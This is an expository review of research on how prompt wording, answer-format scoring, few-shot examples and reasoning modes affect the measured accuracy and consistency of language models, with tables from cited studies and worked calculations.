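Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They compared two ways of scoring. The conventional method used label probability on three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap on NarrativeQA (questions about long stories), and extraction rules on MATH (mathematics problems). SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, had no conventional scorer. The alternative method used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

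The largest change they describe is for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. By label probability, its accuracy ran from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. According to the judge, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. So even under the template where it seemed to be guessing, nearly nine in ten of its replies were correct. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the range was probably 1.7.)

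Rankings of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | | | 0.81 |

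The fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures, because the conventional figures on the multiple-choice sets cover only the four open models, and adding three stronger models makes a stable ranking easier to get. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the correlation among the four open models only to 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template. On MATH the judge made no difference. Hua and colleagues attribute this to that benchmark's scoring rules, which recognise equivalent expressions, so a good set of rules may be as reliable as a judge.

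Three students also marked a sample of replies, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their marks agreed closely with the judge's except on NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed among themselves too. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues present this as further support for their view, but it also means that for 27% of the questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, whether the model got the answer right depended on the wording. Gemma 2's total on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, even though 14% of its sampled answers there changed between right and wrong under at least one template, because the gains and losses cancelled, as they do for the invented model B.

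The argument is therefore well supported for total scores but less so for individual answers. It also covers only changes to the template. Hua and colleagues altered no test items, so their results don't explain the drops on AdvGLUE. Of their six benchmarks, only NarrativeQA has questions about a given text.

### Lost accuracy and unreadable answers

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) kept the strict scoring and measured how much it harmed the results. Mehta tested four instruction-tuned models on seven question-answering tasks, including BoolQ and ARC-Challenge. Each question was put into five templates, which Mehta calls wrappers, that differ mainly in the form of answer they request: the bare answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between start and end markers, or some reasoning followed by a final answer. Each combination of task, model and wrapper had 200 items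 and five runs, giving 140,000 replies in total.

Mehta reports two spreads across the wrappers for each model and task. The Format Sensitivity Index is the spread in accuracy. The Parseability Sensitivity Index is the spread in the share of replies in which the extraction program can find an answer. Both are given here as averages over the seven tasks, in points.

| Model | Weights | Format Sensitivity Index | Parseability Sensitivity Index |
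|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Models lost accuracy when the scoring program could not read their replies. The JSON wrapper told models not to use Markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies to it began with a code fence, the row of marks that sets off code in Markdown. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON replies and marked 0.7% correct, far below what guessing would get on these tasks. A program that removed the fences first might have read many more of the replies.

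To find out how far readability explains accuracy, Mehta fitted a regression that also allows for differences between models, tasks and wrappers. Ten points fewer readable replies went with 8.2 points less accuracy. The conclusion that format failures cause most of the spread is probably right, but the regression adds little support, because the scoring rule itself ties the two quantities together:

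accuracy = share of readable replies × accuracy among readable replies

If about 80% of readable replies are correct, a slope of about 0.8 follows almost automatically. The equation is more useful for separating accuracy lost to unreadable replies from accuracy lost to wrong answers. Suppose a new wrapper lowers the readable share from 90% to 60% and accuracy from 72% to 48%. The readable replies are 80% correct both times, which suggests that the model got worse at following the format but not at answering the questions. The method fails when very few replies are readable. Only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies were readable, and a quarter of those were correct, but they are too unusual to reveal much about the rest.

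Mehta also cut every reply off at 24 tokens. A model that followed the instruction to reason first would often have hit this limit before giving its answer, so the limit caused some of the unreadable replies. Qwen2.5 presumably kept its reasoning extremely short.

Qwen2.5 may have been more stable partly because it was by far the largest model. Size doesn't explain the differences in sensitivity among the other three, since Phi-4 has twice as many weights as Mistral and was much more sensitive. The way these models format their answers, which depends on training, seems to matter more. The readability of Qwen2.5's answers hardly varied, so its spread of 2.4 points must be either a small effect of the wrapper on the answers themselves or chance.

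### How far to trust a judge

A smaller spread doesn't by itself show better scoring, because a judge that accepted every reply would reduce any model's spread to zero. *OSReward* (2026) found that model judges can be lenient. When judging whether a computer task had succeeded, they wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes.

Judges that are given the correct answer, like the one Hua and colleagues used, are less prone to this. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which uses such a judge for legal questions, people accepted and the judge rejected 10.8% of the answers, while the reverse happened for only 0.9%. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that showing judges the correct solution removed 85% of their wrong acceptances but raised their wrong rejections from 9 to 12. Some of those rejections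 were of correct answers in an unexpected form, an error that judges are meant to avoid.

A weak language-model judge can score replies less accurately than a simple extraction rule. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers on replies from 36 models to 15 benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the rule scored 89.0% of replies correctly, compared with 99.1% for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and 50.2% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. On the conversational reading set CoQA, accuracy fell to 80.9% for the larger Qwen3 and 67.0% for the rule. The reference marks came from another language model, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time.

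Judges can also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) takes up Hua and colleagues' proposal and measures how much prompt sensitivity the judge itself adds. The researchers gave 25 judge models two equivalent wordings of the same instruction, and subtracted the disagreement that appeared when a judge saw the same wording twice. Rewording lowered agreement by a further 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was factually correct, and 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. After the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the first two drops clearly exceeded their two-point threshold.

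These judges had no correct answer to compare with, and judging coherence is harder than matching "favourable" to "positive". Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instruction the same for every template, so its wording couldn't directly create a difference between templates, though it could still make two papers with different judges hard to compare. When Hua and colleagues replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation of Gemini's own scores fell from 2.0 points to 0.5.

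### What remains when the answers are readable

Some differences between prompts remain when unreadable replies are excluded. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts for sorting documents into sixteen categories, then repeated the comparison without the documents that had any unreadable reply. The gap between two of the prompts shrank from 1.28 to 0.79 points for a Qwen model but grew from 2.40 to 2.90 for Mistral 7B. These gaps are small, but they are unlikely to be chance because the test had over 38,000 documents.

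Larger changes remained in *Look at the Text*, in which Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured the entropy of the chosen answers in bits. The entropy fell from 0.87 to 0.56 for Gemma 7B when they read the written answers instead of the probabilities, and stayed at 0.52 for Mistral 7B. A question on which one answer in eight differs from the rest has an entropy of 0.54, so the order of the options still changed a fair number of answers. Better scoring also can't settle how to treat a reply like GPT-4's "neutral" to a garbled sentence, because the reply does differ from the label in the answer key.

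Counting unreadable replies as errors can also be justified. If a company's software needs "positive" or "negative" and receives a paragraph, it can't file the review, even if the paragraph is sound. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) deliberately counts such replies as wrong because they are partly a failure to follow instructions. Mehta recommends that developers restrict the model's output to a fixed format as it writes, which many providers support. For software that does this, a test of whether the model follows the format mostly measures a problem that has already been fixed.

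*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the opposite approach for multiple-choice questions. It applies extraction rules first, sends any replies the rules can't parse to a judge, then excludes those that are still unclear and reports how many it excluded. Excluding replies can inflate the score of a model that becomes incoherent on hard questions. If 72 of 100 replies are correct and 10 are unreadable, the score is 72% when the unreadable replies count as wrong and 80% when they are excluded. Readers need both scores to see the effect of the exclusions.

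### Comparing generations

Newer models generally follow a requested format better, so strict scoring can make them look better at understanding, or more robust, when only their formatting has improved. The version of GPT-3.5 that scored 18.9% on clean film reviews in the tests by Liu and colleagues is an extreme case. Hua and colleagues retested two older models, and for Llama 2 7B Chat the judge raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9% and cut the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8. They conclude that the older models were already fairly steady, so newer models haven't fixed a weakness. Two models are too few to settle that, but the result is a good reason to doubt any trend in robustness measured only with strict scoring.

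The error doesn't always favour the newer or larger model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked every model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then worked out how many points strict scoring deducted for unreadable replies and how many for readable answers that didn't match the key.

| Model | Task type | Lost to unreadable replies | Lost to failed matches | Total loss |
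|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | Reading | 18.1 | 5.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Reading | 0.1 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Reading | 0.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Reading | 0.0 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | 23.8 |

The larger models put their answers in the right place but often wrote more than the answer key contained. On multiple-choice questions, strict scoring lowered Qwen3 32B's score by about 20 points more than Qwen3 4B's, and moved the larger model down 18 places among the 36 models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports a similar distortion on MMLU, where Gemma 3 27B scored higher than Qwen3 32B under extraction rules but lower when people or a judge marked the replies.

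Rescoring doesn't always change a ranking much. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* rescored its Korean replies with better extraction rules, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. But testers can check the effect of rescoring only if they keep the replies. Without them, published scores for the GPT models that OpenAI has withdrawn can't be corrected.

### Comparing zero-shot with few-shot

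Examples show a model what form the answer should take, so strict scoring tends to exaggerate how much they help. Suppose a model judges 85 of 100 reviews correctly both with and without examples, but words 15 of those correct answers in its own way without examples and only one with them. String matching would score it at 70% without examples and 84% with them, and a reader would mistake the 14-point difference in wording for an improvement in judging sentiment.

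*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that changing the scoring method reversed the ranking of few-shot and zero-shot prompts on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Few-shot prompts did better under the usual scoring program, which takes the last number in a reply as the answer. Zero-shot beat every other setting when the researchers instead read the number the model put in the requested box. The form of the examples also seems to matter a great deal. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), multiple-choice examples about everyday knowledge helped a model considerably on multiple-choice arithmetic, but much less on arithmetic that called for a plain number.

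The same bias affects comparisons of robustness. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* reports that FLAN's scores varied less between templates when the prompt included examples, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the first example reduced sensitivity most in Qwen1.5. Both results would make sense if a single example is enough to fix the form of the answer, though examples could also make the task itself clearer. Examples may also have contributed to the stable conventional scores that Hua and colleagues found on MATH, the only benchmark for which they describe using few-shot prompts.

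## Reasoning models and the falling value of examples, 2024 to 2026

If examples mainly show a model what form its answer should take, they should help less when the model can work out the form itself. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a good test of this idea. The first reports on these models described examples as harmful, but later results are mixed, especially on language understanding.

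### Medprompt, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested it on medical exam questions in *From Medprompt to o1*. They had earlier developed Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4. For each question, Medprompt finds similar solved questions, adds explanations written by GPT-4, and takes a majority vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled.

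On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, GPT-4 had scored 78.9% without examples and 81.4% with five, and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt had reached 90.2%. With a plain zero-shot prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0%. Five examples lowered its score, and Nori and colleagues, who ran each test three times, call the decrease significant. Examples had inconsistent effects on their other medical test sets. The voting step still raised accuracy on every set.

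DeepSeek made a stronger claim in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an open reasoning model. It found R1 sensitive to prompts, wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and advised users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. The main text has no scores to support the claim about few-shot prompting, and R1's published F1 of 92.2 on the reading dataset DROP comes from a prompt with three examples.

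According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 guide to o1 advised against asking the model to reason step by step, which it does anyway, and warned that examples or extra background text might not help and could hurt.

### Examples on understanding tasks

Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026), in *The Brittle Compass*, tested reasoning models on Slovak news about migration. One task was to find the places that migrants in a sentence were leaving or heading for. The researchers wrote each prompt in English and in Slovak. The table gives F1 scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice because the paper lists it as both a reasoning and a non-reasoning model.

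| Model | Zero-shot, English | Few-shot, English | Zero-shot, Slovak | Few-shot, Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-reasoning | 77.1 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 63.4 | 84.9 | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 78.3 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 75.3 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 55.5 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 54.0 |

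Examples helped four of the five reasoning models with the English prompt and four with the Slovak one. R1 gained 1.8 points in English and lost 0.6 in Slovak, but the test set had only about 165 sentences, so it got roughly three more right in English and one fewer in Slovak. These results show little sign of a consistent decline, but not much benefit either.

Examples helped Gemini more with reasoning than without it. Its zero-shot scores with reasoning are so low that it may have been returning the right places in the wrong form, which examples would correct. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because Harvan and colleagues asked the non-reasoning models to reason step by step in their replies.

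They also had models judge how closely an article concerned migration. R1's F1 rose from 54.4 to 64.3 with English examples and fell from 46.5 to 45.2 with Slovak ones. These scores are less trustworthy because the human annotators often disagreed and because ten of the 48 published scores are exactly 47.09, which would happen if several models gave nearly every article the same label.

*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) reports that R1, given five examples, was 99.31% accurate at telling positive from negative texts. A zero-shot prompt could beat that by at most 0.69 points, so the examples can't have done much harm. With five levels of sentiment, R1 reached an F1 of 91.39, which leaves more room for a difference in either direction.

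### Examples in mathematics and logic

The losses are clearer on reasoning problems. *Absurd World* (2026) tests whether models can reason about situations with absurd rules. In the paper's basic test, R1 solved every problem zero-shot but only 88% to 98% when given examples, depending on the rules.

Competition mathematics gave a different result. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), several smaller versions of R1 did best on AIME24, a set of 30 problems, with one example, and more examples often lowered their scores. The largest reported gain was 467%, for the version with 32 billion weights. Since no score can exceed 100%, that model must have solved at most five of the 30 problems with the direct prompt used as the baseline. DeepSeek reports 79.8% for the full R1 on the same contest. Such a low baseline suggests that the example fixed a problem with the prompt or the scoring, so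 the gain is weak evidence that the example taught the model any mathematics.

Some of the decline in the value of examples began before reasoning models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* compared older and newer instruction-tuned models on mathematics after correcting the scoring. Worked examples improved the reasoning of Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the smallest Llama 3.2, but didn't help Qwen2.5, even the 1.5B version. The researchers suspect that newer models have already seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more add nothing.

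Examples still changed which problems a model solved. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made 183 errors zero-shot and 182 with eight examples, but it missed only 91 problems in both settings. It solved another 183 problems, about 14% of the set, in only one of the two settings.

### Why examples stop helping, and why they might hurt

The simplest explanation for why examples don't help is that they repeat information already in the instruction. Harvan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of a classification prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 97.3 with the full prompt, 97.7 without the examples, 96.0 without the task description and 32.6 without either. It needed either the examples or the description, but not both. GPT-4o mini depended more on the description, and its score fell from 97.3 to 73.7 without it.

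*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* supports this with a cruder test. Replacing half of the words in the worked examples with "XXX" barely changed the accuracy of most Qwen2.5 models, and the largest sometimes did slightly better, so the content of the examples had contributed little. The researchers also report that the model paid little attention to the examples while writing its answer, but this is weaker evidence because it is based partly on one part of one model's network and a single question.

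However, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 73.1 with the full prompt and 86.0 after Harvan and colleagues removed the examples. Redundancy can't explain why the examples lowered the score, so something in them must have hurt the model's performance.

Examples may discourage reasoning. If the prompt shows three questions, each followed directly by its answer, a model may copy the pattern and answer at once. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, offers this hypothesis to explain its results. Three answer-only examples made models notably worse at mathematics and science, where intermediate steps matter, but helped most of them with question answering and summarisation. In the earlier *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), by contrast, examples helped with medical reasoning and hurt language understanding. The type of task therefore doesn't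 determine whether examples help.

A better test is to include the reasoning in the examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* did so with solutions written by R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model. These generally worked better than the standard worked examples but in most cases no better than zero-shot prompts, so missing steps can account for only part of the problem.

This explanation is harder to apply to o1-preview because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. Nori and colleagues found that prompts that made o1-preview reason for longer made it more accurate, so examples that cut its reasoning short would plausibly make it less accurate. They also report that few-shot prompts used more tokens than a carefully worded instruction and did worse. If that token count includes the examples themselves, it can't be used to tell whether the model reasoned less.

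Another possibility is that examples make the prompt too long. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models up to 160 examples of software requirements, classified by whether they describe what a program does or how well it should do it. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples, then slowly got worse. DeepSeek V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. If length were the problem, one would expect a slow decline after many examples.

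Length is a much less convincing explanation for losses after only one or two examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models without reasoning sort 200 news articles into four topics. These are the models' F1 scores by number of examples.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
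| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |

Llama 3.3 lost 27 points with two short examples and recovered more than half of that with five. The choice of labels is a likelier cause than prompt length, since five examples hurt less than two. A prompt with two examples can show at most two of the four topics, and the majority label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 would then pull answers towards those two. Dwivedi and Soni don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for Llama 4 Scout, which did as badly with eight examples as with one. Some of Scout's loss may come from replies that the answer-reading program couldn't read, since only the Llama 3.3 scores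 are marked as corrected for that fault.

For reasoning models, their training may also play a part. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, by having it write 16 answers to each question and rewarding the correct ones. The training then strengthened or weakened each answer according to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The prompt template for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning held a short instruction and one question, with no solved examples. A few-shot prompt is therefore unlike anything in that stage of training, and the model may not use it well. DeepSeek doesn't offer this explanation, and R1-Zero still reached an F1 of 89.1 on DROP with three examples in the prompt, so the unfamiliar format didn't stop it from answering.

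### Reworded prompts

When R1's instructions changed but its prompts contained no examples, the results didn't fit DeepSeek's description of the model as sensitive to prompts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, 404 of them on reading comprehension and the rest on logic. Ku used three zero-shot prompts: a plain question, one that assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one that demanded only the letter of the answer.

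| Model | Plain question | Expert role | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ, 32 billion weights | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| R1 distilled, Llama 8 billion | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

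None of the overall differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that every pair of prompts was equivalent to within two points. High accuracy also limits how many answers can change between right and wrong. GPT-5 made about 12 errors with the plain question and 15 with the letter-only prompt, so at most 27 of its 1,037 answers can have changed.

The last two models in the table are small ones trained to imitate R1's reasoning. At 60% accuracy, they had far more room to vary than the other models, yet their totals stayed within 1.5 points across the three prompts. But Ku could not establish equivalence for them, and hundreds of individual answers could have changed without moving the totals much. Three prompts are also too few to find a model's worst case. In Ku's smaller test of 77 questions, the Llama-based model's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 70.1%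 when it was asked for only the letter, but this difference vanished in the larger set.

In a narrower test, *ReasonIF* (2025) found that switching between two wordings of the request made little difference to how well three reasoning models followed instructions on how to write their reasoning. Neither experiment shows that reasoning caused the stability, because neither repeated the comparison with reasoning switched off.

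### The same model with reasoning on and off

Several 2026 models let users make that comparison. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models ten moral dilemmas, each worded two ways, and checked whether the verdict stayed the same.

| Model | Same verdict, reasoning off | Same verdict, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
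| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The models were already so stable without reasoning that there was little room for improvement, and a difference of one dilemma is not meaningful. Reasoning had a larger effect when the researchers changed the demographic details of a person in the dilemma. It reduced inconsistent verdicts from 30% to 10% of dilemmas for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5, but there were only ten dilemmas, so these are changes of two dilemmas and one. Moral verdicts have no answer key, so the test measures only consistency.

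The Slovak experiment offers a rough comparison on an understanding task, if changing the prompt's language counts as changing its wording. With zero-shot prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in the two languages differed by 11.4 points without reasoning and 2.6 points with it. But when the prompts included examples, the gap was larger with reasoning, at 6.0 points compared with 1.2. The reasoning version was less accurate in both languages, with and without examples, so its smaller zero-shot gap was no advantage to a user.

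Reasoning may do more to make a model's answers consistent when the prompt stays the same. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested recall of facts and counted how many questions a model got right in at least a given share of its attempts. For GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, reasoning raised both the number of questions they got right at least once and the number they got right most of the time. If reasoning had only made the answers more varied, the second number would have fallen. It did fall for Gemma 3, which has no built-in reasoning and was prompted to reason. This suggests that the benefit comes from training a model to reason, and that prompting an ordinary model to reason doesn't work as well.

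Even trained reasoning doesn't help on every item. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), switching it on made some correct answers wrong, though it corrected more than it spoiled. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning raised accuracy on questions about what people mean or intend by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered accuracy in several other categories. The most consistent model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, was consistently right on only 74% of the questions.

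The effect of reasoning may also depend on the number of examples. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6 27B on tasks that involve individual characters, with zero, one and four examples. With one example, Qwen did better with reasoning off. For Gemma 4 31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks. Handling characters is quite different from understanding a text, so these results are only weak evidence about sentiment or inference tasks, but they are a reason to test how reasoning and the number of examples interact there.

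A model can also become more stable without agreeing more with a dataset's labels. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared formal logic with the inferences people accept in everyday speech. For example, "You must post this letter" formally implies "You must post this letter or burn it", but few people would accept the inference. Reasoning models varied less across patterns of inference than other models did. But when logic and everyday judgement disagreed, reasoning models often matched everyday judgement less well than non-reasoning models built on the same base model. Natural language inference datasets usually take their labels from ordinary readers, so a reasoning model could score lower on them by following formal logic.

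### New exams and the leading models

New exams offer some evidence of how models perform on unfamiliar data. Ku's 77-question law exam came from April 2025, after the developers of all eight models had finished collecting training text. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on it and 98.8% on the older questions. Four of the models made no errors on the 27 reading comprehension questions. Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, and it scored 98.2%, higher than on MedQA. High scores on the older exams therefore can't be due only to memorised answers. But the new law exam had the same publisher and style as the old ones, so it offers little evidence of how models handle a change of subject, such as from film reviews to reviews of washing machines.

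Most of these comparisons also leave the test items unchanged, so they don't show how reasoning affects errors caused by typos, misleading sentences or the adversarial word swaps of AdvGLUE++. A reasoning model might identify a sentence about foreign television as irrelevant to a question about domestic television, or its reasoning might focus on that sentence. A model's stability when the instruction is reworded doesn't indicate which is more likely.

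The results also predate the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Earlier updates to GPT-4 showed that a newer version can be less robust than the one before. Fable 5.2 always reasons, so testers can't compare its performance with reasoning on and off, but they can still give it the same altered items with and without examples.

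## Why robustness can stay weak while accuracy rises

A model's accuracy can rise without its answers becoming more consistent. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, could both score 80% with each of two prompt templates, while only A gets the same items right both times. Researchers have proposed several reasons why real models behave like B. Most explain either why a new template changes the answers or why a changed test item lowers the score, but not both.

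### What training and selection reward

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Developers average this loss over all the training text, without directly comparing the model's answers to two wordings of the same item. The average slightly favours consistency, but only if both wordings occur in the training text. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another has an average loss of 0.308, while a model that gives it 0.75 both times has a loss of 0.288.

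Average accuracy lacks even this small bias toward consistency. Getting two items right under only one of two wordings raises it as much as getting one item right under both. High accuracy requires consistency only when it is very high. With two wordings and an average accuracy of *a*, the share of items that can switch between right and wrong is at most 2(1 − *a*), which is 40% at an accuracy of 80%, 20% at 90% and 4% at 98%. This is why GPT-5's results on the law exam could vary only slightly.

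Developers also train several versions of a model and usually keep the one with the highest average score. Even Sadrieh, whose thesis is about consistency, used average performance to choose which saved version of each model to test. In that thesis, simply training on more wordings gave the highest accuracy, while other methods gave the steadiest answers on individual items. Someone choosing between the finished models by accuracy would therefore have rejected the steadier ones.

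This explains why inconsistency can persist through training, but not what causes it. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were much less sensitive to formatting than small open models, since their developers presumably also trained and selected them mainly for good answers.

### Training on several wordings at once

When training on several wordings of each item did not reliably make individual answers steadier, Sadrieh looked for the reason in the gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss. Standard training averages the gradients from all the wordings, so they can partly cancel.

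Suppose three wordings of an item give gradients of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 for the same weight. Their average is +0.2. Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two repairs, sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradients to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining gradients and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Here the total is +0.6, so the result is the average of +0.6 and +0.3, which is +0.45. The other repair, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of the gradients instead of the smallest 20% and scales up the rest.

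The conflict between wordings is milder than Sadrieh's figure of 57% of weights with a conflict suggests. That figure is high partly because a weight counts even if only one wording conflicts with the others. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the gradients from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The lowest similarity between any two wordings was 0.29. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth, which is roughly what one would expect from five gradients of equal size with a similarity of 0.54.

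The repairs provide better evidence that the conflicts matter. They used the same items and wordings as plain mixing but nearly halved the variation on individual items. A lack of varied wordings in the training data therefore can't be the whole cause, and the way training combines the wordings must also play a part.

However, resolving the conflicts also changes the size of the updates. In the example, the merged update is more than twice the plain average, much as if that weight had a higher learning rate. Sadrieh didn't tune the learning rate separately for the two repairs, so some of the benefit could come from larger updates. The near-halving also applies only to the models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights, where all the weights were trained. In the two models with 8 billion weights, training changed only a small set of added weights.

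Gradient conflict can't be the original cause of prompt sensitivity either. GPT-3 was highly sensitive to its prompts even though OpenAI had not trained it on several wordings of the same instruction.

The kind of sensitivity also differs between datasets. The interaction between wording and item accounted for 54% of the variability on average, but only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset on which a few templates did badly on nearly all items. Choosing a better template would fix much of the problem there. The interaction share was also lower in larger models. It was 41% for the larger Qwen3 and 66% for the smaller one, and 53% for the larger Llama and 57% for the smaller one.

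### Interactions between words

A model can give the same answer under two templates while combining the words of the question differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this by hiding words and recording how the model's output changed. They use the score

*v* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%.

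Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose the score for "beginner" is 2.0 when both words are visible, 0.3 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The interaction between the two words is

*I* = 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6

Separately, "green" adds 0.2 to the starting score of 0.1, and "hand" adds 0.1. That makes 0.4, and the other 1.6 appears only when the words occur together. The general formula for a set of words *S* is

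*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)<sup>|*S*| − |*S*′|</sup> *v*(*S*′)

where the sum runs over every subset *S*′ of *S*, including the empty one, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The score *v*(*S*′) is the model's output when only the words in *S*′ are visible. Qin and colleagues also measure a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one of its words is visible.

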